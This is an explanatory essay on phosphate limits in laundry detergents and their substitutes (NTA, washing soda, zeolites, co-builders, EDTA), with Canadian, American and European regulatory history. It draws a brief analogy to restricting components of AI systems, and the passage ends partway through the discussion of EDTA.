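# What replacing phosphates in detergents suggests about restricting components of AI systems

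## Detergent builders and the idea of a regrettable substitution

In the decades after the Second World War, manufacturers added large amounts of phosphates, which are salts containing phosphorus, to laundry powder to help it work in hard water. Wash water carried the phosphorus into lakes and rivers, where it fed algae. In 1970 governments began to limit how much phosphate a detergent could contain. People still wanted what phosphates did for their laundry, so each limit raised the question of what would replace them and whether anyone had examined the replacement.

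The same question comes up when a government restricts one part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system while people still want what the system does. There is no established literature comparing detergents and AI, so the comparison has to be judged on the details of each case.

### What a builder does

A detergent cleans mainly through its surfactants, which are molecules with one end that clings to water and another that clings to grease, so they can lift oily dirt off cloth and carry it away. Hard water contains calcium and magnesium ions (electrically charged atoms) picked up from rock such as limestone. These ions react with the most common surfactants, leaving less to clean with. This happens to some extent even in soft water, because the dirt on clothes adds minerals too. A builder is the ingredient that binds or removes the calcium and magnesium so that the surfactants can work.

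One way to do this is to precipitate the hardness, or turn it into a solid. The carbonate in washing soda (sodium carbonate) combines with dissolved calcium to form calcium carbonate, the main component of chalk and limescale. This softens the water, but in hard water some of the solid settles on the fabric, making it stiff and harsh, and some settles inside the machine.

The other way is to sequester the hardness. A sequestering agent takes hold of a metal ion and keeps it in solution, where, as the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) of detergent phosphates explains, it can no longer take part in other reactions. The calcium is still in the water, but it does no damage and goes out with the rinse. (Zeolites, a later replacement, soften water by a different route: they are porous solids that give up sodium and take in calcium.)

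Sodium tripolyphosphate, the phosphate that most detergents used, is a very good sequestering agent. Its chain of three linked phosphate groups carries several negative charges in water and softens the water by firmly binding positively charged calcium ions. According to the Commission, it also prevented and removed crusts on fibers, improved the wash generally and acted as a carrier for other ingredients. It kept loosened dirt from settling back on the cloth and dissolved iron from staining it. The Commission found no concerns for human health in its use in detergents.

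So a replacement had to do several jobs, and few single substances could do them all. That is why some later formulas pair a main builder with a small amount of a co-builder, such as a polycarboxylate, to support it. Manufacturers also had a large quantity of phosphate to replace. According to Prince and Bruce (1972), in *Development of Nutrient Control Policies in Canada*, laundry powders sold in Canada before the limits contained 28% to 66% sodium tripolyphosphate.

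### How detergent phosphorus reached the algae

Eutrophication is the over-enrichment of water with nutrients, which feed heavy growths of algae. When the algae die and sink, bacteria break them down and use up the oxygen in the deep water. Fish and other animals near the bottom then suffocate or leave.

Algae need many elements, but they stop growing when the one scarcest relative to their needs runs out. Prince and Bruce, who worked for Canada's environment department, estimated that algae contain about 7 tons of nitrogen and 40 tons of carbon for each ton of phosphorus. They compared these ratios with those in Lake Erie, which had 175 tons of available carbon for each ton of phosphorus in its western basin and 700 tons in the other basins. Nitrogen was slightly more than sufficient in the west and two to three times what algae needed elsewhere. Phosphorus would therefore run out first,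 so its supply determined the size of the bloom.

Industry representatives and some scientists disputed this at the time, arguing that carbon from sewage was an important cause of the blooms. Prince and Bruce replied that natural sources gave Lake Erie at least 25 times as much carbon as sewage did. They added that levels of bicarbonate, the main form of that carbon, had hardly changed in the lower Great Lakes in a century, while algae had increased immensely. The second point is harder to answer, because a nutrient whose supply has stayed level is a poor explanation for a large increase in algae.

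In August 1964, oxygen disappeared from the bottom of Lake Erie's central basin over about 2,600 square miles, roughly a quarter of the lake's area, as Eberly recounts in *History of the Phosphate Detergent Ban in Indiana* (1974). This made the issue political, and two months later the United States and Canada asked the International Joint Commission, an advisory body they had set up by treaty in 1909, to study pollution in the lower Great Lakes.

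Litke's *Review of Phosphorus Control Measures in the United States* (1999) links the rise in phosphorus inputs after 1950 to fertilizer and manure as well as detergent. But most fertilizer phosphorus stays in the soil, whereas detergent phosphorus goes down the drain. Prince and Bruce put detergents at about half of the phosphate in municipal discharges on the Canadian side of Lakes Erie and Ontario and 70% on the American side, which made them the source of about 40% of all the phosphorus entering the two lakes. Detergent's contribution varied by time and place, and the case for a limit was much stronger on Lake Erie in 1970 than in much of Europe forty years later. The European Commission cited a British estimate that laundry and dishwasher detergents together supplied 25% of the phosphorus in domestic wastewater, and a 2009 model that put their contribution to eutrophication risk at under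 6% in northern Europe and the central Baltic.

A rival remedy was to leave detergents unchanged and remove the phosphate at sewage works. Prince and Bruce wanted sewage treatment too, but argued against relying on it alone. Treatment plants would take years to finance and build, and many would spend less on chemicals if less phosphorus reached them. Some sources, such as lakeside cottages and the overflowing combined sewers of older cities, would never be connected to a suitable plant.

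### The limits, from 1970 to the present

In 1969, after receiving its advisory boards' findings, the International Joint Commission called for an immediate reduction of phosphorus in detergents and its complete replacement by 1972. Eberly quotes the commission as asking for "environmentally less harmful substitutes". The replacement was therefore meant to be better than the original from the start, though nobody had yet settled what it would be.

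Canada acted first, capping laundry detergents at 20% phosphate from August 1, 1970. That limit was measured as phosphorus pentoxide and is equivalent to 8.7% phosphorus. The government expected it to cut detergent phosphate entering Canadian waters by 25% to 30%. It planned to lower the limit to about 2.2% phosphorus in 1972, but the change took effect in 1973. Canada lowered the limit again, to 0.5%, from July 1, 2010.

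The U.S. Congress failed to pass a national ban, and the states acted instead. Indiana limited phosphorus in detergent to 8.7% from January 1, 1972, and became the first state to lower the limit to zero, from January 1, 1973. Its legislature later allowed up to 0.5% for traces left by manufacturing. The industry challenged the state laws in court and lobbied against them, mostly without success, and then began to sell phosphate-free products. In 1994, American manufacturers voluntarily stopped using phosphates in household laundry detergent nationwide.

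The European Union adopted a common limit much later. As of June 30, 2013, *Regulation (EU) No 259/2012* (2012) bars consumer laundry detergents with 0.5 grams or more of phosphorus in the recommended dose for a standard hard-water wash. *Annex VIa* (2012), which the regulation added to the older detergents law, sets a threshold of 0.3 grams of phosphorus per standard dose for dishwasher detergents as of January 1, 2017. The dishwasher rule took effect later because legislators expected good alternatives to be widely available by then.

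The European rule limits phosphorus in grams per wash, so a manufacturer cannot comply by diluting the powder and telling people to use more of it, as a percentage limit would allow. The rule also covers every phosphorus compound, which its preamble says is meant to prevent companies from swapping one for another. The legislators still allowed small amounts of phosphonates, which the phosphate-free formulas needed, but warned that growing use of them might also become a concern.

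The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/405* (2026) keeps these limits and provides for the Commission to assess whether they could be lowered, with the aim of phasing out phosphorus if possible. The new regulation applies from September 23, 2029, according to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Detergents and cleaning products* (2026), and the older one remains in effect until then.

### Three claims inside one phrase

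In chemicals policy, a regrettable substitution is the replacement of a hazardous chemical with an alternative that later proves equally harmful or brings new risks (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026, *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*). The standard example is bisphenol A (BPA), a hormone-disrupting ingredient of plastics and till receipts. Many manufacturers replaced it with a close relative, bisphenol S (BPS), which *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) found to have hormonal activity of the same order of magnitude. The European Commission restricted BPA in receipt paper through *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2235* (2016), whose preamble named BPS as the likely substitute and noted that it might do similar harm. The European Chemicals Agency still expected BPS paper to make up 61% of the EU market in 2022.

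Definitions of regrettable substitution vary. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* (2024), which traces the concept to 2011, also counts a similar substitute that nobody has tested broadly enough. The term then covers both replacements known to be harmful and replacements that nobody knows much about. The familiar warning that bans only produce something worse combines three claims: that a substitute will appear, that it will be unexamined, and that it will be worse. A substitute could appear and be well examined, or be unexamined but no worse, so each claim needs its own evidence.

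The claim that a substitute will appear is about demand and about what else can do the job. Companies like "drop-in" replacements, chemicals so similar to the old one that factories and products need little change, but according to the 2024 review, a similar structure often brings similar toxic effects. Sometimes, though, a different product or a different habit replaces the ingredient. Liquid detergents already contained almost no phosphate, and some had no builder at all and made up for it with more surfactant. Prince reported more than a year of acceptable washing at home with a low-phosphate liquid and some washing soda.

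Whether a substitute goes unexamined depends on timing and on who pays for the research. The American record on this is poor. In 1965 a presidential science committee advised looking for a non-phosphate additive if detergents proved to be a major cause of the problem. In 1967 the Interior Department set up a joint task force with industry, whose representatives outnumbered the government's by almost two to one, and by 1969 its stated aims no longer mentioned phosphate substitutes. Eberly reports that over the same period the department gave more than $500,000 to the detergent trade association and three companies to study removing phosphate from sewage, but that up to 1969 it made only one grant to an independent laboratory to develop a substitute. Eberly was defending the Indiana law and disliked the industry, but his source for the grants is the record of congressional hearings. Canada,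 the United States and Sweden did jointly study the leading candidate, nitrilotriacetate (NTA), though it soon ran into trouble in the United States.

Modern chemicals law has a similar gap. Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, the amount of safety data a company must supply rises with the tonnage it sells. Dosunmu and colleagues observe that a substance sold at 1 to 10 tons a year may have no data on long-term toxicity. If a competing substance is then restricted, sales of the substitute can grow faster than the evidence about its safety. More study would help, although the BPS case shows that a bad substitute can be adopted even when regulators foresee the problem.

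The hardest of these claims to establish is that a substitute will be worse, because the two harms have to be compared on a common scale. Phosphate damaged lakes by fertilizing them, but it did not poison the people who used it. A replacement could be more toxic, gram for gram, and still leave the lakes healthier. Whether it is worse overall depends on how much of it reaches the water and how one weighs a risk to people against a dead lake bottom. Suspicion of a substitute is not enough to show that it is worse. People had already worried about NTA for several years when *The rationale for a ban on detergent phosphate in the Great Lakes* (1977) stated that neither NTA nor any other phosphate substitute had proved to be a public health problem.

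### Components and capabilities in AI

The same questions can be asked about the components of AI systems that a rule could restrict. An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer uses specialized chips to process a large collection of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the parameters until the model does its task well. The developer then builds the model into a product.

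A component is any part or input of an AI system that a rule can single out, such as a training dataset, a type of model or an amount of computing power. A capability is something the system can do, whichever components make it possible. For example, software that matches faces against a database of photographs is a component that can help a system follow a particular person across a city, which is a capability. Similarly, a collection of virology papers in the training data is a component that can help a system acquire the capability to give useful help with a dangerous experiment. Regulators often restrict components because they are easier to define and check for. Regulators can list datasets and count chips, but finding out what a model can do requires testing, which doesn't catch everything.

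Phosphate helped detergents wash clothes in hard water, but it also fed algae in lakes such as Lake Erie. The harm came from the component alone, so legislators wanted a replacement that washed just as well without feeding algae. With AI, they are often worried about the capability itself. If a city bans face matching to stop the tracking of people in public, and the police can soon track people equally well by other means, the ban has failed, even if the new method brings no new dangers. A working substitute can therefore be enough to defeat a restriction on AI. If the objection is instead to a flaw in the component, such as software that misidentifies some groups of people more often than others, the case is closer to phosphate, and a replacement without the flaw would be a real improvement.

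## NTA in the United States and Canada

By 1966, four years before any government set a limit, Procter & Gamble, which made more than half of American detergent, was using nitrilotriacetate (NTA) in place of some of its phosphate. NTA is a strong sequestering agent that contains no phosphorus. Forziati (1971), in *Detergent Composition and Water Quality*, calculated that a gram of it binds as much calcium or magnesium as 1.4 grams of sodium tripolyphosphate. Eberly reports that by 1970 the company was using NTA to replace a quarter of the phosphate in one-third of its laundry detergent. In full-page newspaper advertisements that spring, the company promised to eliminate phosphate eventually, without waiting for proof that this would help the lakes.

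Other companies were also moving to NTA. The National Toxicology Program's *Bioassays of Nitrilotriacetic Acid (NTA) and Nitrilotriacetic Acid Trisodium Salt, Monohydrate* (1977) puts production in 1970 at 150 million pounds, of which 86% to 92% went into detergents. NTA was already on sale when the first phosphate limits came in, and the limits gave manufacturers a reason to use far more of it.

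### What anyone knew about NTA in 1970

In *Viable Substitute Proposed for Detergent Phosphates*, a *Washington Post* column published that May, the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1970) called NTA remarkably non-toxic in short feeding experiments. He added that very little had been published about long-term harm to people or ecosystems, which put knowledge of NTA roughly where knowledge of the pesticide DDT had been twenty years earlier. NTA breaks down much more readily than DDT, so it was less likely to accumulate. Lederberg worried more about the partly broken-down products, which scientists understood poorly, and how they might react with chemicals such as chlorine.

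In March, Wolf (1970), who directed criteria and standards at the federal Bureau of Water Hygiene, sent Lederberg the bureau's report on NTA and remarked on the "large gaps" in it. He also asked whether someone should study any such chemical fairly completely before it spread through the environment. Charles Johnson, head of the federal Environmental Health Service, was more optimistic in public. *NTA Is Best*, a trade-press item, reported that he had told the detergent industry's convention that NTA might be the best substitute so far.

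By October the doubts had reached Congress. Vanik (1970), a representative from Ohio, estimated that Americans would put 2 billion pounds of NTA a year into their waters if it replaced phosphate altogether. He also listed several hazards, drawn largely from an article by Samuel Epstein. Sewage plants broke down NTA less completely as its concentration rose. A two-year test had found no cancer in rats, but had found kidney damage and more deaths among the males. NTA might pick up mercury from river mud and carry it into drinking water, and it might form nitrosamines, some of which are potent causes of cancer. Officials told Vanik they were studying all of these hazards except nitrosamine formation, for which they had no money. Vanik was drafting a bill to require government approval before any new chemical product went on sale.

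For policy purposes, NTA was therefore an unexamined substitute, because people had studied it far less than a plan to release billions of pounds of it required.

### The suspension and the missing study

Experiments on rats and mice at the U.S. Public Health Service suggested that NTA might increase the power of mercury and cadmium to cause fetal malformations. The suspected cause was NTA's ability to bind metals, which made it a good builder but might also let it carry cadmium across the placenta. Because of these findings, the Surgeon General asked manufacturers in December 1970 to stop using NTA in detergents, and they agreed.

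These results were preliminary, and more than six years later the National Toxicology Program still described the report behind them as unpublished, so outside scientists had no published doses or litter counts to check. According to Prince and Bruce, the Canadian government generally thought that the findings needed verification but justified caution about using NTA in large quantities.

Later tests did not support the fear. Canada's drinking-water guideline, *Nitrilotriacetic Acid (NTA)* (1990), cites two 1972 studies by Nolen and colleagues in which rats drank water containing NTA and either cadmium or methylmercury. NTA did not increase the malformations, and given alone it caused none in mice, rats or rabbits. In *The effects of various chelating agents on the teratogenicity of lead nitrate*, another team injected pregnant rats with lead nitrate, either alone or bound to NTA or other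 sequestering agents. The bound lead was no more harmful to the fetuses than lead alone, and sometimes less. The test was demanding because injection into the blood bypasses the gut, which would otherwise keep out some of the dose.

These studies are strong evidence against the original alarm. But without details of the first experiment's methods, there is no way to tell whether its result came from a higher dose, a different design or chance.

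The government hardened its position before the 1972 studies appeared. On September 15, 1971, Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld declined to approve NTA for detergents. Time reported that four federal agencies, including the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), made the announcement together, and that Steinfeld advised housewives to "use a phosphate detergent." Some of these agencies had warned the public about phosphates for years.

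### Washing soda returns

With NTA gone, American companies that had to remove phosphate turned mostly to sodium carbonate, the old washing soda. Carbonate powders had already returned to the market in 1970, before the suspension removed their strongest competitor.

Forziati, an EPA scientist, described the new powders in a talk in May 1971. They contained 50% to 85% sodium carbonate, about 6% sodium silicate, and a surfactant. In his research, Forziati confirmed that carbonate left solids in the fabric, as it was known to do, and found that it also made cloth wear out faster, although one manufacturer denied any problem. Whites turned yellow where the water contained iron.

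The powders were also more alkaline. In solution they had a pH of about 10.5, against 9.9 for a phosphate detergent. The pH scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 0.6 means about four times the concentration of hydroxide ions, which make a solution caustic. This matters most for small children. Swallowed alkalis dissolve the lining of the throat and esophagus, and solid ones stick to it, as *Accidental Trisodium Phosphate (TSP) Ingestion in a Child* explains. Such accidents are commonest at about age two. (Trisodium phosphate is itself a strongly alkaline phosphate, so a product could contain phosphorus and still be caustic.)

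It is much less clear how many children the switch injured. *Detergent toxicity survey* (Seabaugh, Bayard and colleagues, 1977) provides the best evidence on the products themselves. It covers detergents surveyed between 1971 and 1976 to check compliance with the federal law on hazardous household substances. Of 145 detergents with both chemical and animal results, 81% irritated or corroded the esophagus of rabbits, and all of them irritated rabbits' eyes. But these figures do not separate carbonate powders from phosphate ones. The chemistry makes extra injuries plausible, but it gives no estimate of their number.

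Carbonate was an improvement for lakes. Forziati worked this out with a short calculation that needed no new experiments. He estimated from the phosphorus in treated sewage that wastewater contained about 60 milligrams of detergent per liter, then assumed that everyone switched to a given formula and used the same amount. A powder with 40% sodium carbonate would add about 14 milligrams of bicarbonate per liter to the 310 already there, an increase of less than 5%. A rival product containing 30% sodium perborate would leave wastewater with about 2 milligrams of boron per liter, enough to harm sensitive plants, which suffer at 0.5 to 1.

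### Canada resumes using NTA

In Canada, too, manufacturers had started to add small amounts of NTA after the August 1970 phosphate limit, and the major ones suspended it when the American results came out. But Canada's limit stayed in force and was about to become stricter, and the companies went back to NTA. Matheson (1977), in *Nitrilotriacetic Acid (NTA) in the Canadian Environment*, puts the average NTA content of Canadian detergents at 6% in early 1972 and 15% in 1973. Canadians used 250 million pounds of detergent in 1973, containing 37.5 million pounds of NTA. By 1977 the amount of NTA had risen to 27,299 metric tons, or about 60 million pounds.

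In late 1971 the Canadian government set up a national program to find out where NTA went. Federal scientists sampled treated tap water across the country once a year. Procter & Gamble took monthly samples of tap water and of river water above and below the sewer outfalls in 13 Ontario municipalities, and sent them to a laboratory at the University of Missouri.

The main seller measured its own chemical, which is an obvious weakness. But the two laboratories compared results on shared samples, and where both detected at least 10 parts per billion (ppb), the company's readings were higher on average than the government's. This is some reassurance that the company did not understate the levels. Individual readings were still rough, and Matheson thought the true value might be anywhere from half to double the reported one.

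Over four annual rounds, from December 1972 to 1975, 48 of 779 samples contained 10 ppb or more of NTA. Most samples were collected in cold months, when bacteria break down NTA slowly, so the sampling was more likely to catch high levels than low ones. The positive samples clustered in places such as the Montreal area, and Quebec had few sewage plants with biological treatment. The highest sustained levels were in Brantford, Ontario, which drew its water from a small river. Its tap water usually contained 15 to 30 ppb and once reached 50 ppb.

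A more sensitive survey in the winter of 1976–77 covered 70 municipalities. *Nitrilotriacetic Acid (NTA)* reports an average of 2.8 ppb in drinking water and a maximum of 30.4 ppb, with levels above 10 ppb at 14% of the locations. "Rarely above 10 ppb" therefore describes the early rounds fairly but slightly understates the levels in the later survey. In three communities, about a quarter of the 102 private wells tested had detectable NTA, at 15 to 250 ppb, but those wells also showed other signs of sewage contamination, which was the more urgent danger.

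The program also produced evidence about Vanik's fear about mercury. Matheson reports that NTA did not mobilize the mercury in the heavily polluted mud of Lake St. Clair, and that small plants treating household sewage released no significant extra metal. In laboratory experiments, stirring sediment into water containing NTA dissolved metals, but only until the NTA broke down. The WHO's *Nitrilotriacetic acid in Drinking-water* (2003) lists the release of heavy metals from sediments among NTA's effects, so the risk was real, though small under Canadian conditions.

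### From the drain to the tap

Treatment and dilution explain the low readings. At the 1973 rate of use, a city's wastewater contained about 5 milligrams of NTA per liter. A well-run sewage plant using oxygen-using bacteria removed about 95% of it at 20°C but only 50% at 5°C. A sewage lagoon that froze over and ran out of oxygen removed almost none. A river or lake then diluted whatever was left.

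| Removal | Left in treated sewage | After tenfold dilution | After hundredfold dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (20°C) | 0.25 mg/L | 0.025 mg/L | 0.0025 mg/L |
| 50% (5°C) | 2.5 mg/L | 0.25 mg/L | 0.025 mg/L |
| None (frozen lagoon) | 5 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L | 0.05 mg/L |

Canada's limit for NTA in drinking water, set in 1990, is 0.4 milligrams per liter. In warm weather the concentration in treated sewage was below that before the sewage reached the river. In winter the sewage needed a little over sixfold dilution to meet the limit. At hundredfold dilution the winter figure is 0.025 milligrams per liter, or 25 ppb, which is in Brantford's usual range and one-sixteenth of the limit. The table doesn't account for any further breakdown in the river, so it should overstate what reached the tap.

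The limit itself has a wide margin built in. It starts from a two-year feeding study in which rats showed no kidney damage at 10 milligrams of NTA per kilogram of body weight a day. *Nitrilotriacetic Acid (NTA)* divides this by 1,000: a factor of 10 for differences between species, 10 for differences among people, and 10 because much higher doses cause tumors. The result is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. For a 70-kilogram adult who drinks 1.5 liters of water and gets 80% of all NTA that way, the limit comes to

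0.01 × 70 × 0.80 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.4 milligrams per liter.

The WHO uses the same study and the same factor of 1,000 but allocates only half of the tolerable intake to drinking water, and arrives at 0.2 milligrams per liter.

Canada's experience does not apply directly to the United States, where the plan was to replace far more phosphate. Forziati's method gives about 17 milligrams of NTA per liter of wastewater for a complete switch, more than three times the Canadian level. On a cold day, half of that diluted tenfold would be about 0.86 milligrams per liter, twice the later Canadian limit, but diluted a hundredfold it would be well under the limit. Full replacement would probably have been safe for cities on large rivers and lakes but a problem for towns that drew water from a small stream just below a sewage plant.

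### The cancer tests

The cancer results came in January 1977, six years after the suspension. The National Toxicology Program reports tests at two laboratories. In one, groups of 24 male and 24 female rats ate food containing the sodium salt of NTA at 200, 2,000 or 20,000 parts per million for two years. At the top dose, 9 of the 24 males and 4 of the 24 females developed kidney tumors, compared with none of the 24 untreated males. Tumors of the ureter appeared in 8 males and 6 females, and cancer spread to other parts of the body in 5 animals of each sex.

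The second laboratory's tests lasted 18 months and used 50 animals of each sex per dose, but only 20 of each sex as controls. At 15,000 parts per million of the acid form, 24 of 44 male mice had kidney tumors and 12 of 48 female rats had bladder tumors. None of the controls had either. Lower doses produced a few urinary tract tumors, but too few to be statistically significant.

NTA can cause cancer in rodents, but the highest dose given to rats in the two-year test works out to 840 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A Canadian adult drinking 1.5 liters of average tap water a day took in about 4.2 micrograms of NTA, or 0.00006 milligrams per kilogram, so the rats' dose was about 14 million times larger. Even a person who always drank water at Brantford's highest reading would have received less than a 700,000th of the rats' dose.

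Some carcinogens may carry a small risk at any dose, so a big gap in dose is not enough by itself to rule out a risk. The argument for a threshold depends on how NTA causes tumors. NTA does not appear to damage genes directly. At high doses it disturbs the balance of zinc and calcium in the urinary tract, which injures cells, and years of injury and regrowth can lead to tumors. If that is right, doses too small to injure the kidney should not cause cancer. People also absorb less NTA than rats do. Eight volunteers who swallowed 10 milligrams excreted about 12% of it in their urine, while rats excrete 70% to 95% of a dose that way.

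One later result narrows the gap somewhat. In 1981 Goyer and colleagues reported kidney tumors in 15.8% of male rats that drank water with 1,000 parts per million of the sodium salt for two years, compared with 2.7% of controls. Each group had more than 180 animals. The dose, about 70 milligrams per kilogram a day, was one-twelfth of the top dose in the earlier rat test but still over a million times the average Canadian intake. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes NTA as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on whether it can cause cancer, not on how likely it is to do so at the levels in tap water.

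### The alarm as an argument against phosphate laws

The detergent industry was fighting phosphate limits before anyone raised the alarm about NTA. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* describes how companies lobbied heavily and campaigned to blame carbon for the algae while they were moving to NTA. Procter & Gamble had been the one major producer that seemed willing to give up phosphate, and it had invested in NTA to do so. Its position changed in September 1971. Eberly writes that after the Surgeon General's announcement, the company fully supported the trade association's legal attack on the state and local laws.

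The announcement helped that campaign because opponents could now cite the country's chief health official in favor of phosphates. Steinfeld went further and called the whole controversy "a classic case of environmental extremism and governmental ineptitude." The industry also paid some of the experts who argued for keeping phosphates. Procter & Gamble paid $5,850 plus expenses to an environmental engineer who testified at two of the three federal hearings in 1971 and submitted a statement to the third.

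The alarm mattered less in court. Judges upheld the laws, apart from Chicago's ban, which McMillan (1973), in *Soap and Detergent Association v. City of Chicago*, struck down for burdening trade between states. His decision depended on where the city's sewage went. Almost all of it flowed away from Lake Michigan into the Illinois River, which had so much phosphate from other sources that removing phosphate from detergents made no difference to algae. McMillan accepted that the industry had spent several million dollars looking for a substitute without success and had fallen back on soda ash, which was cheaper and cleaned less well. Chicago had a ban again by 1984.

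The Canadian government kept its phosphate limit separate from the question of whether to use NTA, so bad news about NTA did not become a reason to drop the limit. Prince and Bruce wrote in 1971, while NTA was suspended in both countries, that the goal of cutting phosphate to very low levels did not depend on NTA, because researchers were also testing citrates and other ways of washing. This was optimistic about citrates, whose sequestering power Matheson later judged inadequate.

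### What the withdrawal cost

On this evidence, NTA was a poorly studied substitute that did fairly well when people studied it more closely, rather than a regrettable substitution. American companies withdrew it because of a preliminary result that later experiments contradicted.

The pause in December 1970 was still reasonable. Officials had a hint of fetal harm, NTA was heading toward hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and long-term research was thin and underfunded. The cancer findings of 1977 show that NTA did deserve more study. The advice of September 1971 is harder to defend. It sent people back to phosphate detergents, which had a well-documented effect on lakes, to avoid a harm that nobody had confirmed. The government could first have published the experiment and had another laboratory repeat it.

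Estimates of the cost to households compare phosphate-free powders with phosphate ones, so they only hint at what NTA would have saved. The Virginia State Water Control Board's *A Report on the Costs and Benefits of a Phosphate Detergent Ban* (1985) cites Procter & Gamble's figure of $11.30 a year per household, in 1980 dollars, for the extra bleach, fabric softener and hot water that people used in states with bans. The company also claimed that carbonate shortened the life of clothes by 6% in hard water, a loss of about $45 a year based on its estimate of household spending on washables. The state's task force halved the spending estimate, which reduces the loss to about $22.50, and counted no loss in areas with soft water, where 64% of Virginians lived. Two of Procter & Gamble's competitors said that their phosphate-free products cleaned as well for a similar price.

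The other harms, which have no monetary estimate, include any injuries from more caustic powders and any phosphorus that reached lakes because the alarm delayed a law or persuaded people to go back to phosphate.

In 1971 EPA joined the announcement against NTA, and for some years it relied on sewage treatment to control phosphorus in the Great Lakes. By 1977 its Great Lakes office supported bans on detergent phosphates, partly because of the favorable assessment of NTA in *The rationale for a ban on detergent phosphate in the Great Lakes*. NTA did not regain its place as the leading substitute in the United States. When the Virginia State Water Control Board surveyed the market in 1984, sodium carbonate was still the usual builder in phosphate-free powders.

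## Zeolites, polycarboxylates and EDTA in Europe

Most European manufacturers replaced the phosphate in their laundry detergents with zeolites rather than washing soda. Zeolites are porous crystals of aluminum, silicon and oxygen that soften water by exchanging sodium for calcium. Zeolite A, the main type in detergents, appeared in 1976 in powders that still contained some phosphate, and in 1983 in phosphate-free powders.

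Floyd, Zarogiannis and Fox (2006), in *Non-surfactant Organic Ingredients and Zeolite-based Detergents*, estimated that two-thirds of the laundry detergent sold in the 25 countries then in the EU was phosphate-free. The share ranged from 15% in Poland to 100% in Germany and Italy. The European Commission had hired their employer, the British consultancy Risk & Policy Analysts, to find out whether the ingredients used alongside zeolites were safe.

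### Why zeolites need co-builders

Phosphate dissolves in the wash, so it can reach calcium anywhere, including deposits on the cloth. A zeolite stays solid, so it takes calcium out of the surrounding water but can't remove calcium that has already settled on a fiber. Zeolite powders also contain a lot of sodium carbonate, which can leave the same chalky deposits on clothes as the American carbonate powders. Manufacturers therefore add a soluble co-builder. At first they used phosphate, but polycarboxylates worked much better.

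Polycarboxylates are long chains made from acrylic acid, either alone or with maleic acid. A small amount slows the growth of calcium carbonate crystals and keeps crystals and loosened dirt suspended until the rinse carries them away, whereas a sequestering agent needs enough molecules to bind all the metal ions it has to control. HERA's *Polycarboxylates used in detergents (Part I)* (2014), an assessment by an industry-led program, stresses that their dispersing effect does not depend on binding metals. The concern that NTA might pick up metals from river mud therefore applies much less to polycarboxylates.

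### A contrast that had mostly disappeared

The Commission's scientific advisers had already concluded that zeolites would cause no toxicity problems but wanted to know more about the co-builders. Floyd and colleagues expected the move from phosphate to zeolites to bring in new ingredients, whose risks they could weigh against the benefit of less phosphorus. They listed 50 ingredients other than surfactants, summarized the properties of each, and looked more closely at 11 groups that were slow to break down or had some other worrying property.

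The study found that phosphate detergents also contained many of the same co-builders, including polycarboxylates and phosphonates. Household detergents contained little NTA or EDTA (another sequestering agent), and overall consumption of the two had not changed much as countries went phosphate-free. The study concluded that a further move to zeolites was unlikely to increase the risks significantly, but called for more evidence to confirm this.

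Its typical recipes show where this conclusion holds:

| Ingredient | Phosphate powder, before 1990 | Zeolite powder, before 1990 | Phosphate tablet, 2000s | Zeolite tablet, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main builder | 20–25% | 25% | 25–47% | 25% |
| Polycarboxylates | 0% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Phosphonates | 0–0.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Sodium carbonate | 5% | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| Perborate or percarbonate bleach | 14% | 24% | 12–16% | 15% |

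The two tablets are much alike apart from the main builder, but the two older powders differ in other ingredients too. In the 1980s, phosphate-free powder did put a new polymer into sewage. The difference shrank later, partly because makers of phosphate tablets began to use polycarboxylates too. The usual account, that a restriction replaces one known pollutant with several unfamiliar ones, therefore fits the powders of the 1980s better than the products on sale in 2006.

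The older recipes also differ in their bleach. In 2005 Austria proposed that the EU classify one bleach, sodium perborate, as toxic to reproduction. Perborate contains boron, so if the recipes are typical, early zeolite powders may have put more boron into wastewater than the phosphate powders they replaced. The table doesn't separate perborate from percarbonate, which contains no boron, so the size of any increase is unknown.

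Total use of polycarboxylates is another reason not to conclude from the study that nothing changed. The study put consumption in EU detergents at about 50,000 metric tons a year. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2009) gives an industry estimate of 80,000 tons for 2007 and links the increase to the reformulation of phosphate-free laundry products. Some of that increase may only reflect better counting, because the consultants also estimated that Europeans used 2.4 million tons of zeolite laundry detergent a year, which at 3% polycarboxylate would already contain 72,000 tons. By 2011 consumption had fallen to 54,000 tons, which HERA attributes to people switching from powders to liquids.

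The study also estimated that removing detergent phosphorus at British sewage works would cost up to €416 million a year, which it scaled up to about €2 billion for the whole EU. It put the cost of reformulating 1,000 products at roughly €20 million. The €2 billion is an upper limit, because many towns would have to remove phosphorus from human waste anyway, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the cost of reformulation. The case for zeolites therefore did not depend on the co-builders being entirely harmless.

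### EDTA and NTA

Bacteria barely break down EDTA (ethylenediaminetetraacetic acid). In 1987 the sewage entering a treatment plant in Zurich contained 30 to 150 micrograms of EDTA per liter, and so did the water leaving it. In rivers, sunlight quickly destroys EDTA bound to iron, which may be about 30% of the total. The rest lasts much longer and can draw metals out of sediment, possibly into drinking water.

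EDTA's direct toxicity is low. In standard laboratory tests, 1 milligram per liter is enough to affect algae, but largely because EDTA takes up metals that the algae need to grow. Natural water contains enough metal to make up for this, so the EU's risk assessors used a figure of 22 milligrams per liter, from tests on water fleas. In the 1980s, river water in several European countries mostly contained less than 0.06 milligrams per liter, over 350 times lower. The assessors also did not expect EDTA's effect on heavy metals to endanger aquatic life. They were more concerned about large industrial users. In 1998 the treated water from one Finnish sewage plant contained 5.8 milligrams per liter.

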